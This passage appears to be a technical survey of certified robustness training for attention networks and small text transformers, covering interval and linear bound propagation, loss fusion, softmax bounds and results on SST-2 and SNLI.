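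It is not known whether trained networks do either. Jia and colleagues trained an attention network with IBP but did not report its attention weights. It certified about as many examples as a simpler model that sums the word vectors of each sentence, which one would expect if attention had become unimportant or if the task never needed it. Three measurements would do much to settle the question: how evenly the trained network spreads its attention, how large its values are, and how much accuracy it loses when every attention weight is replaced by 1/n.

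The switched-off ReLUs described earlier are a measured shortcut of this kind in convolutional networks. Shi and colleagues, in their work on short warm-ups, also warn that training can trivially satisfy a penalty on wide intervals by making the network's outputs small, which is the same shortcut as shrinking the values.

For transformers, the nearest evidence is from Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. They tracked attention entropy, which is highest when attention is uniform and zero when it is all on one token, and found that very low entropy accompanies unstable training. To test for a causal link, they multiplied all the attention scores of a vision transformer by ten partway through training. Doing this at epoch 10 pushed entropy to near zero and made training unstable. When they did it at epoch 50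 instead, the network recovered, but with lower accuracy than an undisturbed one.

They contrast this with rank collapse, in which all tokens have the same representation and the gradients to queries and keys vanish. Uniform attention gives every token the same attention output, so a certified loss that flattens attention pushes towards rank collapse, and only the residual connection keeps the tokens distinct. Ordinary training can push the other way. Zhai and colleagues prove that the lowest possible attention entropy falls exponentially as the query and key matrices grow, and larger matrices also widen the score intervals. A loss that combines both objectives may therefore push the scores in opposite directions, but their experiments did not include certified training.

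### A small enough radius

The only convergence proof for IBP training also depends on a small radius. In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) studied a two-layer ReLU network and trained only its first layer. They proved that IBP training reaches zero training error with high probability if the network is wide enough and the radius is below a certain limit. Above that limit, their proof gives no guarantee at any width, whereas for ordinary training of such networks, sufficient width guarantees convergence.

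The permitted radius shrinks with the cube of the number of training examples and with the 2.5th power of the input's dimension, so it is far below any radius used in practice. Convolutional networks still train at radii well above this limit, so exceeding it does not mean that training fails. The proof does not cover attention.

### Ramp-up and mixing weights

Ramp-up keeps the score intervals narrow early in training, while the queries and keys still receive a gradient. This may matter more in attention than elsewhere, because once the intervals are too wide, the certified loss can hardly narrow them again. That prediction comes from the formulas, and the relevant ablations used other architectures.

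Jia and colleagues increased the size of the word boxes and the weight on the certified loss together during training. In other runs, they held one or both at their final values from the start. They tested three classifiers of film reviews, which were a model that averages word vectors, a convolutional network, and an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text word by word). The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 development examples.

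| Schedule | Averaged word vectors | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both increase | 68.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Full box size from the start | 46.6% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
| Full certified weight from the start | 69.8% | 74.5% | 63.0% |
| Both full from the start | 66.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

When training started with full-sized boxes, the convolutional network lost 5 points and the other two lost about 20. Most of the drop for those two disappeared when the certified loss also had its full weight from the start, so a large radius alone does not explain it. Plausibly, while the certified loss has little weight, the network learns features with very wide intervals, which it then has to unlearn. The best schedule in all three columns kept the certified weight fixed and increased only the box size, though with 1,000 examples its lead of one or two points could be chance.

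The LSTM is the closest of the three to attention. It multiplies its activations by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 produced by a sigmoid, whose slope has the same form u(1 − u). In a separate test, Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any other. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy, but only after 50 epochs of ordinary training followed by 50 epochs of ramp-up. Without the ordinary phase, training got stuck in poor solutions.

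Even with ramp-up, IBP training fits its training data poorly. The convolutional review classifier reached only 86% clean accuracy on its training examples, while an ordinarily trained one reached 89% on new reviews. Making the IBP-trained classifier deeper or wider did not help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

### Gradient clipping and word vectors

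Gradient clipping scales down the gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, so that one batch with enormous bounds cannot wreck the weights. Jia and colleagues clipped at 0.25 for every model, including the one with attention, but did not test training without clipping. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, name the lack of clipping, the lack of ramp-up and the network's depth as major causes of unstable IBP training on an 18-layer convolutional network, but they did not separate the three effects.

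Gradient clipping limits exploding gradients but doesn't help with vanishing ones. It scales the whole gradient by the same factor, so when the values produce a very large gradient, clipping also shrinks the already small gradient to the queries and keys.

The learned word-vector layer described earlier acts at the input end of the network. It should help attention twice, since narrower word boxes narrow both the queries and the keys, but its benefit was measured on the convolutional text classifier. That benefit depended on drawing the boxes after the layer. When Jia and colleagues drew them before it, performance reached the same limit as without the layer.

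### Starting weights and penalties

Shi and colleagues draw their starting weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

√(2π) / n

where n is the number of inputs to the unit. The average size of a weight is then √(2/π) times this, or 2/n, which brings the growth factor given earlier to 1. For a layer with 32,768 inputs, these weights are about 40 times smaller than under Xavier initialisation.

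They also add two penalties during ramp-up and phase them out as the radius reaches its full value. One applies when a layer's average interval width exceeds the input's by more than a set factor. The other balances active and inactive ReLUs by comparing how much each group contributes to the layer's mean and variance. The results below are for a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over five runs of 160 epochs, with error rates converted to accuracies.

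| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without batch normalisation | 42.9% | 30.6% |
| With batch normalisation after every layer | 46.2% | 33.0% |
| … and the new starting weights | 45.4% | 32.4% |
| … and both penalties, but not the new starting weights | 47.6% | 33.7% |
| … and both penalties and the new starting weights | 48.3% | 34.4% |

Batch normalisation accounted for more than half of the total gain. The new starting weights did not help by themselves but added 0.7 points once the penalties were in place. Shi and colleagues suggest that smaller weights also reduce the variation in the network's outputs, which may harm the early phase, when certified training is still close to ordinary training.

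The formula has to change for attention because it relies on a ReLU halving the intervals before each affine layer, and no ReLU comes directly before the query, key and value maps. With Xavier's weights, these maps therefore widen intervals by a factor of √n/2, or about 14 for token vectors of 768 entries, the size used in the small version of GPT-2. The query and key intervals both widen by this factor before the queries and keys are multiplied.

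Smaller initial weights, with a standard deviation of √(π/2)/n, would keep the interval widths constant but make attention almost perfectly uniform at the start of training. For token vectors with independent entries of typical size 1, the query and key entries would be only about 0.045. With 64 of them per head, a typical attention score would be about 0.002. The transformer would therefore start in one of the states that the optimiser might otherwise drift into.

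### Losses that mix attacks and intervals

Among the methods that mix the loss under attack with the certified loss, two differ in how they handle very large bounds. With a mixing weight α between 0 and 1, they minimise

- MTL-IBP: (1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss
- Exp-IBP: (attack loss)^(1 − α) × (IBP loss)^α

Exp-IBP and MTL-IBP reach about the same certified accuracy on the seven-layer networks common in certified training, with their special starting weights and long ramp-up. De Palma and colleagues also compared them in a harsher setting, training PreActResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, for 30 epochs without gradient clipping and with full-strength attacks from the start. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Exp-IBP reached almost 20% certified accuracy using IBP bounds, while MTL-IBP reached almost none.

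The scale of the IBP loss explains the difference. In the Exp-IBP run it fell from more than 10¹⁷ in the first epoch to 2.67 in the second. If the attack loss is 1 and α = 10⁻¹⁵, MTL-IBP's interval term is already large, at 100, when the IBP loss is 10¹⁷. When the IBP loss falls to 44, still far too high to certify anything, the term is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and has no influence. A larger α would keep the term relevant for longer but make the initial loss far larger. With the same attack loss and α = 0.1, Exp-IBP's combined loss is about 50 at the start and 1.1 when the IBP loss reaches 2.67, so a single α works throughout.

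MTL-IBP adds α times the gradient of the IBP loss, while Exp-IBP uses the gradient of that loss's logarithm. Interval widths multiply from layer to layer, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

De Palma and colleagues tried to improve MTL-IBP by raising α and the radius of the intervals gradually over 25 epochs. This ramp-up allowed them to use α = 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹⁵, and the lowest IBP loss on held-out images fell from 44.5 to 9.9. Guessing evenly among ten classes would give a loss of 2.3, so the network still had almost no certified accuracy. In another experiment, on photographs of house numbers, adding the interval term with MTL-IBP seemed to make the network more vulnerable to strong attacks than training on the attack loss alone.

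These problems grow with depth. At the start of training, PreActResNet18's IBP loss was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the five- and seven-layer networks. De Palma and colleagues also tested ForwAbs, a penalty that takes less compute because it estimates the output widths by passing the radius through the absolute values of the weights alone. The coefficient that worked best on CIFAR-10 was 10⁻¹⁰ for the seven-layer network and 10⁻²⁴ for PreActResNet18.

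A transformer with a dozen blocks has several times as many sequential operations as the seven-layer networks, so it is likely to resemble PreActResNet18 more closely, and Exp-IBP would be the safer choice. But the logarithm only changes the overall size of the IBP gradient. It doesn't change the size of the gradient for the values relative to the gradient for the queries and keys, so it can keep the gradient from exploding but doesn't restore the signal that the softmax bound removes.

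## Training with linear bounds computed by auto_LiRPA

Linear bounds keep some of the dependence between activations that intervals discard, so they could narrow the bounds on attention before its gradients fade. Until 2020, researchers had to derive linear bounds by hand for each architecture. Xu and colleagues automated this in auto_LiRPA, an open-source PyTorch library named for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis. Its bounds are differentiable, so they can serve as a training loss. Xu and colleagues used the library to train text transformers, which no earlier work had done with linear bounds.

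### A backward pass through any graph

The library treats a network as a graph in which each node is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU. The backward pass maintains an inequality of the form

output ≤ A₁h₁ + A₂h₂ + … + d

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the values at the nodes, the A's are their coefficients and d is a constant. A second inequality of the same form bounds the output from below.

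At the start, the output node has coefficient 1 and every other node has 0, so the inequality is just that the output is at most itself. The algorithm then repeatedly takes a node, replaces its value with a linear bound in terms of its inputs, adds the new coefficients to any that those inputs already have, and sets the node's own coefficient to zero. At the end, only the network's inputs have nonzero coefficients.

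The order of these steps matters in a transformer because each token's vector feeds the queries, the keys, the values and the residual connection. The algorithm processes a node only after every node that uses it, so it has already summed the coefficients from all four paths. If one path contributes a coefficient of 2 and another −1.5, the total is 0.5. IBP would add the worst cases of the two paths, as if the coefficient were 3.5.

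Backpropagation visits the nodes in the same order and does the same calculation for affine layers. Bounding a nonlinear operation also requires a pair of lines for a function of one variable, or a pair of planes for a function of two.

### Planes for a product

Attention needs planes for the product of two uncertain numbers. Suppose x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y lies in [l_y, u_y]. Then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) and (x − l_x)(u_y − y) cannot be negative, and multiplying them out gives the planes that Shi and colleagues use in their work on verifying transformers:

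- xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y
- xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y

In the earlier example with 32 tokens, every query entry q and key entry k lay in [0.9, 1.1], so the planes are

0.9q + 0.9k − 0.81 ≤ qk ≤ 1.1q + 0.9k − 0.99

Now suppose that each key entry falls by as much as the matching query entry rises, so that k = 2 − q. The lower plane becomes the constant 0.99, and the upper plane becomes 0.2q + 0.81, which is at most 1.03. The scores therefore lie in [7.92, 8.24], while IBP gives [6.48, 9.68] and the true range is [7.92, 8]. The planes also use the shared query in each row of scores. Subtracting the lower plane for one score from the upper plane for another shows that the two scores differ by at most 1.76, whereas IBP allows a difference of 3.2.

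But the planes can also be looser than IBP. For the square of a number in [−1, 2], the lower plane is −2x − 1, which falls to −5 at x = 2, while the four-corner rule gives a lower bound of −2. Attention lacks the guarantee that Xu and colleagues point out for ReLUs, where a lower line with slope 0 makes the linear bound provably at least as tight as IBP.

### Lines for softmax

Linear methods bound softmax one operation at a time: the exponentials, the reciprocal of their sum and the final multiplication. The exponential is convex, so the straight line between its endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below it. The tangent point must be at most 1 above the score's lower limit, or the tangent would go below zero inside the interval and the lower bound on the sum could become negative. The reciprocal is also convex for positive numbers, so the same two kinds of line bound it. The planes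 described above bound the multiplication.

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviews this construction and a later variant that avoids the final multiplication by working with differences between scores. In its formulas, the tightness of the linear bounds depends strongly on the width of the scores. For example, if 32 tokens have scores with equal centres, the true weight of each token at those centres is 0.031. When the scores have width 0.32, the linear upper bound on one weight, evaluated at the centres, is 0.035, which is tighter than IBP's 0.043. When the width is 3.2, the linear bound is 0.99, while IBP gives 0.44.

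### The cost of each mode

Drawing these lines and planes requires lower and upper bounds on every intermediate node. The modes of auto_LiRPA differ mainly in how they compute these bounds.

| Mode | How it bounds the inner nodes | Cost, as a multiple of one ordinary pass, grows with |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | Intervals | Nothing (constant) |
| Forward | Linear functions of the input, carried forward layer by layer | Number of perturbed input values |
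| Fully backward | A separate backward pass for each inner value | Number of inner values that need limits |
| IBP+Backward | Intervals, then one backward pass from the output | Number of outputs |

Xu and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and four attention heads, which reads up to 32 tokens, each represented by a vector of 64 entries. Forward mode tracks up to 2,048 perturbed input values for every activation. A fully backward method needs bounds on 4,096 attention scores before it reaches the softmax. Because the classifier has only two outputs, IBP+Backward is the only linear mode that needs close to as little computation as IBP, and training repeats that computation for every batch.

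Forward mode is also looser than backward mode in some cases, because it fixes the bounds on a node without accounting for how later layers use that node. On the small ReLU network worked through earlier, it puts the output in [−56, 24.3], which improves on IBP only at the upper end. Backward mode gives [−42, 24.3]. For verification, where speed matters less, Shi and colleagues combined the two. They used a forward process through attention, where every token depends on every other, and a backward process elsewhere. This reduced the computation in the backward part by a factor proportional to the length of the text.

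The weakness of IBP+Backward is that it computes its lines and planes from interval bounds. In the 32-token example, the backward pass can use the limit of 1.76 on the difference between two scores, but its lines for softmax were computed over the wider range that IBP allows. IBP+Backward therefore helps most when the intervals are already fairly narrow.

### Loss fusion

With K classes, IBP+Backward needs a lower bound on up to K margins, and its cost grows with K. Loss fusion removes this dependence by bounding the loss itself. Let gᵢ be the correct class's logit minus the logit of class i. The cross-entropy loss is then

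loss = log S, where S = exp(−g₁) + exp(−g₂) + … + exp(−g_K)

The usual method bounds each margin from below and substitutes the bounds into this formula. Loss fusion adds the exponentials and the sum to the network's graph, so S is the only output and one backward pass gives an upper bound on it. Since the logarithm is increasing, the logarithm of that bound is an upper bound on the loss.

Fusion can also tighten the bound. Suppose there are three classes and the margins over the two wrong ones are 1 + t and 1 − t, with t anywhere between −1 and 1. Each margin can fall to 0, so the usual method bounds the loss by log(1 + 1 + 1), or about 1.10, even though the two margins cannot both be 0 at once. Fusion bounds each exponential from above with a straight line, and t cancels when it adds the lines. The resulting bound is log 2.135, or about 0.76, which is the true worst case.

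Xu and colleagues prove that fusion is at least as tight as the usual method when both start from the same bounds on the margins. This guarantee does not apply in practice, because fusion builds its linear relaxation from IBP bounds, while the usual method uses the tighter linear bounds.

On four image networks with a fixed batch size, training with fused linear bounds took between 2.8 and 4.8 times as long as ordinary training, and IBP took between 1.9 and 3.1 times as long. For the seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, fusion reduced training time from 4.7 to 2.8 times that of ordinary training. The savings were far larger on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Without fusion, the same network took 196 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 4.4 times with fusion, when each method used the largest batch that fit in memory.

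A sentiment classifier gains almost nothing from loss fusion because it has only two classes. The correct class's margin over itself is always zero, so there is only one margin to bound with or without fusion, and no other margin it could cancel with. If the linear bound on that margin is tighter than the IBP bound, fusion gives a slightly looser bound on the loss, because the straight line used to bound the exponential lies above it everywhere between the endpoints.

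### A limit on the number of replaced words

Text attacks often have a substitution budget δ, the largest number of words an attacker may replace at once. The interval rules for a transformer cannot use this budget, because even when δ = 1, any word might be the one that changes, so every word still needs its full box.

A linear bound on the output is a sum with one contribution per word, so the budget is easy to apply. For each word, one computes the contribution of the original and the lowest contribution among its substitutes. Xu and colleagues then find the lowest possible total with dynamic programming, which builds the answer up word by word. Let g(i, j) be the lowest total for the first i words when j of them have been replaced. Then

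g(i, j) = min( g(i − 1, j) + original contribution of word i, g(i − 1, j − 1) + lowest substitute contribution of word i )

The first option keeps word i, and the second replaces it. Suppose the constant term is zero and a text has three words with original contributions of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2 and lowest substitute contributions of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.5.

| Words considered | None replaced | One replaced | Two replaced | Three replaced |
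|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | | |
| First two | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| All three | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The lower bound for a budget δ is the smallest entry in the last row that uses at most δ replacements. For budgets of one, two and three, the bounds are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2. If a positive output means a correct answer, this text is certified against one replacement but not against two.

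The calculation uses the vectors of actual substitutes, so the empty corners of the word boxes affect only the earlier steps. In IBP+Backward, those steps compute interval bounds for the inner nodes, assuming that the attacker can replace every word, however small the budget is.

### Ending with pure IBP

Xu and colleagues train on a weighted average of linear and IBP bounds, as the original CROWN-IBP does, with weight β on the linear bound. For the text transformer, β falls from 1 to 0 over the first 10 epochs, while the word boxes grow to full size. The remaining 15 epochs use IBP alone. IBP ignores the budget, so this last phase trains the network against an attacker who can replace every word, whatever budget the linear bounds used earlier. Xu and colleagues also tried keeping β at 1 with a budget of one word. The resulting models tended to lose certified accuracy when the attacker could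 replace more words than in training.

A brief phase with linear bounds can still improve the final network. Xu and colleagues trained four image networks this way on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and compared them with the same networks trained with IBP throughout. They certified both groups with IBP, so the linear bounds could help only by improving the trained weights. The brief phase raised certified accuracy by two to three percentage points on each image network and by less than one point on the text transformer.

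### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Tighter bounds can help early in training, but using them throughout often makes results worse. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with several kinds of bound and measured certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3. Their tightness score reflects how many images each bound certifies, over a range of radii, on an ordinarily trained network.

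| Bound used in training | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, with β fixed at 1 | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox tracks linear dependence but falls back on an interval wherever a ReLU's input could have either sign. DeepZ bounds such a ReLU between two parallel lines.

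hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it certifies every example that IBP certifies. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox could therefore never give a worse result, as Jovanović and colleagues prove. The problem must lie in how gradient descent behaves on the tighter loss, and they identify two causes.

One is discontinuity. CROWN bounds a ReLU from below with a line of slope 1 if the upper limit of its input is further from zero than the lower limit, and with a line of slope 0 otherwise. Suppose the lower limit is −1. As the upper limit rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the lowest point of the line jumps from 0 to −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore raise the loss abruptly, and the gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. CROWN-IBP has the same problem in its final pass. hBox has a similar one, because it drops the linear dependence as soon as a unit's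 lower limit falls below zero.

DeepZ has no such jumps, but its loss is highly sensitive, meaning it curves sharply as the weights change. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to fix the bounds and found that improving one property often made another worse.

Lee, Lee and colleagues gave a similar explanation in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, based on the smoothness of the loss. The coefficients of a linear bound change with the weights, which makes successive gradients point in different directions. IBP's output bound has no linear coefficients, so it lacks this source of instability. In their measurements, the loss varied far less along each gradient step for IBP than for CROWN-IBP with β fixed at 1.

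Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory behind this argument assumes a continuous loss, which CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox do not have. The objection affects the proof more than the measurements, and both accounts predict that tight bounds should do well at small radii, where the looseness of IBP is harmful and optimisation is easier. Lee and colleagues' results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 fit that prediction.

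| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP, with β fixed at 1 | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.6% | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| 4/255 | 37.2% | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| 8/255 | 29.1% | 24.6% | 30.3% |
| 16/255 | 21.7% | 15.6% | 22.1% |

Their own method, in the last column, resembles CROWN-IBP but chooses the lower line for each ReLU with one gradient step that tightens the bound. This step tends to push the slopes to zero, which also makes the loss smoother. The method beat both alternatives at every radius in the table, which is good evidence that tightness is harmless in itself.

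The same trade-off explains the schedule for β. On a deeper network at 8/255, CROWN-IBP certifies 33.1% of test images if β falls to 0 and 26.7% if it stays at 1. At 2/255, keeping β at 1 gives the better result, 53.8% compared with 47.7%. Lee and colleagues argue that a falling β helps at large radii because it gradually brings in the smoother IBP loss before the network becomes too specialised for small perturbations.

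*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses the problem by smoothing the loss. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes IBP as the method of choice for training, with tighter bounds preferred for verification.

These experiments used networks without attention. The planes that bound products and the lines that bound softmax move continuously as the limits change, so in a transformer the jumps should come only from the ReLU layers. Sensitivity could well be worse, though, because the coefficients of the product planes are limits that depend on all the earlier weights, and attention multiplies several of them together.

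### Newer bounds on softmax

Researchers have since found much tighter bounds on softmax, but have used them only to verify trained networks. Wei and colleagues' best upper bound uses the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, which avoids relaxing each step of softmax separately. In the example with 32 tokens and scores of width 3.2, it lowers the upper bound on a weight from 0.99 to 0.24.

The gain from the new linear bounds varies between networks. Wei and colleagues tested a medium-sized attention network, trained adversarially with PGD, on handwritten digits at a radius of 5/256. The earlier linear bounds certified 30.0% of the images, and the best of the new ones certified 71.6%. On a transformer for film-review sentences, the largest gain was only about two percentage points.

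Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also applied their exact softmax bound after training. They tested it on complete blocks with a residual connection and feedforward layers, as well as on the small attention networks described earlier. On clothing images at a radius of 0.02, the bound raised certified accuracy from 5.6% to 14.0%. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) instead works on the linear bounds for the query-key product, also for verification.

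Some of the alternatives are too slow for training. On computations taken from GPT-2, Ataei found that CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds per bound, while a tighter certificate based on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation, took a median of 10 to 22 seconds. The exact softmax bound is much faster to compute, and most of that time is spent computing the limits on scores and values that it takes as input.

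The exact softmax bound is also continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, so one could train with it. This would fix one of the gradient problems described earlier, because the attention weights in its worst case add up to 1 and so would no longer inflate the gradients reaching the values.

The queries and keys would still lose their gradient when the score intervals are wide. If half the values are 1 and half are −1, and all score intervals have the same centre and width w, the exact upper bound on the attention output is tanh(w/2). Its slope with respect to w falls from 0.39 at w = 1 to 0.00009 at w = 10. Even the best possible bound based on score intervals can therefore train the queries and keys only when those intervals are narrow.

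## Results on text classifiers with attention

Certified training works on text classifiers with a single layer of attention. In the most thorough experiment, a small transformer lost about 3.5 points of clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy came within about one point of its clean accuracy. But nobody seems to have matched this result with a deeper or pretrained text transformer, and the successful experiments avoided several of the difficulties described above.

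### Attention between two sentences

The earliest result comes from Jia and colleagues, who used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier predicts whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The attacker may replace any number of words in the hypothesis but cannot change the premise.

Their network, a decomposable attention model, is simpler than a transformer. Each word attends to the words of the other sentence, and a small feedforward network classifies the result. During training, they increased the box size and the weight on the certified loss over 50 epochs, with the weight reaching 1/2. They then attacked the network with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines 60 altered versions of a sentence for 40 rounds. For comparison, they trained a network that just sums the word vectors of each sentence.

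| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Ordinary | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| Attention | Data augmentation | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| Attention | IBP | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| Summed word vectors | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Summed word vectors | Data augmentation | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| Summed word vectors | IBP | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Data augmentation here means ordinary training with four randomly altered copies of each example added. On the attention network, IBP training beat data augmentation by only 2.9 points against the genetic attack. The larger benefit of IBP training is a stronger proven guarantee, since the true worst-case accuracy of the IBP-trained network must lie between 72.4% and 73.7%, whereas that of the augmented network could be anywhere between 1.4% and 70.8%.

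Jia and colleagues do not give the attention network's clean accuracy. It must be at least 73.7%, because the attacker can always leave the sentence unchanged. The network with summed word vectors fell from 83% to 79%.

SNLI is a weak test of attention. Because the premise is fixed, every attention score multiplies a known vector by an uncertain one, and IBP bounds this product as tightly as it bounds a single affine layer. In a transformer, the query and the key are both uncertain, so the score intervals grow much faster. Jia and colleagues also left out the model's optional attention between words of the same sentence. Summing the word vectors worked just as well, so the task may hardly need attention.

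### A one-layer transformer on film reviews

Xu and colleagues trained a transformer, in which every token attends to every other, and allowed any word in the input to change. They used SST-2, the version of the film-review data that labels each sentence as positive or negative.

Xu and colleagues used the small transformer described earlier, with one layer, four attention heads and 64-dimensional vectors. They truncated texts to 32 tokens and removed the variance from layer normalisation, as Shi and colleagues had done. For comparison, they also trained a bidirectional LSTM of the same width.

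The substitutes are chosen by Jia and colleagues' method. Each word starts with up to eight candidates, which are its near neighbours in a space of word vectors designed to keep antonyms apart. A language model then removes any candidate that makes the sentence much less likely. Xu and colleagues tested substitution budgets of one to six words.

Xu and colleagues trained for 25 epochs on the schedule described earlier. Over the first 10, the word boxes grew to full size while the weight β on any linear bounds fell to 0, and the other 15 used IBP alone. The 10-epoch ramp-up is much shorter than the one on CIFAR-10, where they increased the radius over 800 epochs. For the first 20 epochs, the training data also included every phrase in each sentence's parse tree, and the last five used only whole sentences. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the transformer and 0.001 for the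 LSTM, and clipped gradients to a maximum norm of 10.

The table gives the transformer's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy for each budget, in per cent. The rows for IBP and for IBP+Backward with a budget of six are averages over five runs.

| Training | Clean | Bounds used to certify | 1 word | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | IBP | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
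| Ordinary | 82.0 | Forward | 60.6 | 47.1 | 40.5 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary | 82.0 | Forward, then backward | 65.0 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 41.3 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| IBP | 78.4 | IBP | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| IBP+Backward, budget 6 | 78.5 | IBP+Backward | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| IBP+Backward, budget 1 | 78.5 | IBP+Backward | 77.3 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
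| IBP+Backward, budget 1, β fixed at 1 | 79.2 | IBP+Backward | 77.0 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 74.1 | 73.9 |

After ordinary training, IBP certified only 0.6% of the test sentences, but the best linear bounds certified 65.0% against one substitution and 38.7% against six. The ordinary network was therefore already fairly robust, but IBP's bounds were too loose to prove it. Compared with those linear-bound results, certified training with IBP+Backward increased the share of sentences certified by about 12 percentage points for one substitution and 39 for six.

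### Why the budget hardly matters

IBP gives the same figure for every budget because its rules for a transformer cannot take the budget into account. The 76.6% is therefore a guarantee against an attacker who replaces every word at once.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) builds a budget into IBP for convolutional networks. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method changes one word at a time but multiplies the change by the budget, δ. It computes intervals only after the first affine layer, which in a convolutional network has already mixed neighbouring words. The first layer of a transformer treats each token separately, so the method would make every word's box δ times as wide, giving looser bounds than if the attacker could replace every word.

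IBP+Backward does use the budget when it certifies a sentence, yet its figures are almost as flat. The last 15 epochs train the network against an attacker who can replace every word, so increasing the budget exposes few new weaknesses. The figures also have little room to vary, because they cannot exceed the clean accuracy of 78.5% and are already at 77.4% with a budget of six.

The figures are probably flat because of how the network behaves as well as how the bounds work. Jia and colleagues found something similar when they ran their genetic attack on an IBP-trained convolutional classifier of film reviews. Errors that required many word changes had almost disappeared, so the attack nearly always either succeeded after a couple of changes or failed altogether.

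The last row of the table, which Xu and colleagues label "alt.", confirms that the pure IBP phase matters. For this row, they trained on linear bounds throughout with a budget of one word, and certified accuracy fell from 77.0% to 73.9% as the test budget grew. If the sentences had too few replaceable words for the budget to matter, this row would be flat too. Training against only one substitution did not improve certified accuracy against one substitution, though clean accuracy was 0.7 points higher in this single run.

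The same row is mildly encouraging for tighter bounds. Keeping β at 1 barely reduced the transformer's certified accuracy at the budget used in training, whereas on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 it reduced CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy by more than six points.

### Why linear bounds added so little

IBP+Backward raised the transformer's certified accuracy from 76.6% to 77.4%. The standard deviations over the five runs were 0.3 and 0.2 points, so the gain is probably real. But the IBP-trained network classified only 78.4% of the sentences correctly, so tighter bounds could raise certified accuracy by at most 1.8 points unless the classifier became more accurate.

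Some of the gain may come from certification rather than training. Xu and colleagues certified each text classifier with the same kind of bound they had trained it with, so the IBP+Backward network also had tighter bounds at test time. On CIFAR-10, where they certified both groups with IBP, training on linear bounds still added two to three points. Certifying the IBP-trained transformer with IBP+Backward would separate the two effects.

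There may have been so little room to improve on IBP because training had shrunk the uncertainty before it reached the attention layer. A text classifier can learn to place a word and its substitutes close together, which shrinks the input boxes, whereas the attacker sets the range of each pixel for an image classifier.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained the word vectors of a convolutional text classifier with a loss that pulls each word's substitutes towards it and pushes randomly chosen words away, up to a fixed distance. They then froze the vectors and trained the rest of the network normally for one epoch. This gave 66.9% certified accuracy on SST-2, close to the 69.2% from IBP training without the new loss. Combining the new loss with IBP training gave 77.0%.

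A text classifier can get much of its certified accuracy from its word vectors alone. If Xu and colleagues' transformer did so, its attention layer received only narrow intervals, and the experiment is weaker evidence that certified training can keep bounds tight through attention. Measuring the interval widths of its attention scores would show whether this happened.

### The transformer was more stable than the LSTM

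In this experiment, the results varied much less between runs for the transformer than for the LSTM, although attention's bounds can grow quickly, which might be expected to make certified training erratic. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs, in per cent, with certified accuracy at a budget of six.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
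| Transformer | IBP | 78.4 ± 0.34 | 76.6 ± 0.30 |
| Transformer | IBP+Backward | 78.5 ± 0.08 | 77.4 ± 0.19 |
| LSTM | IBP | 79.8 ± 1.09 | 76.2 ± 1.67 |
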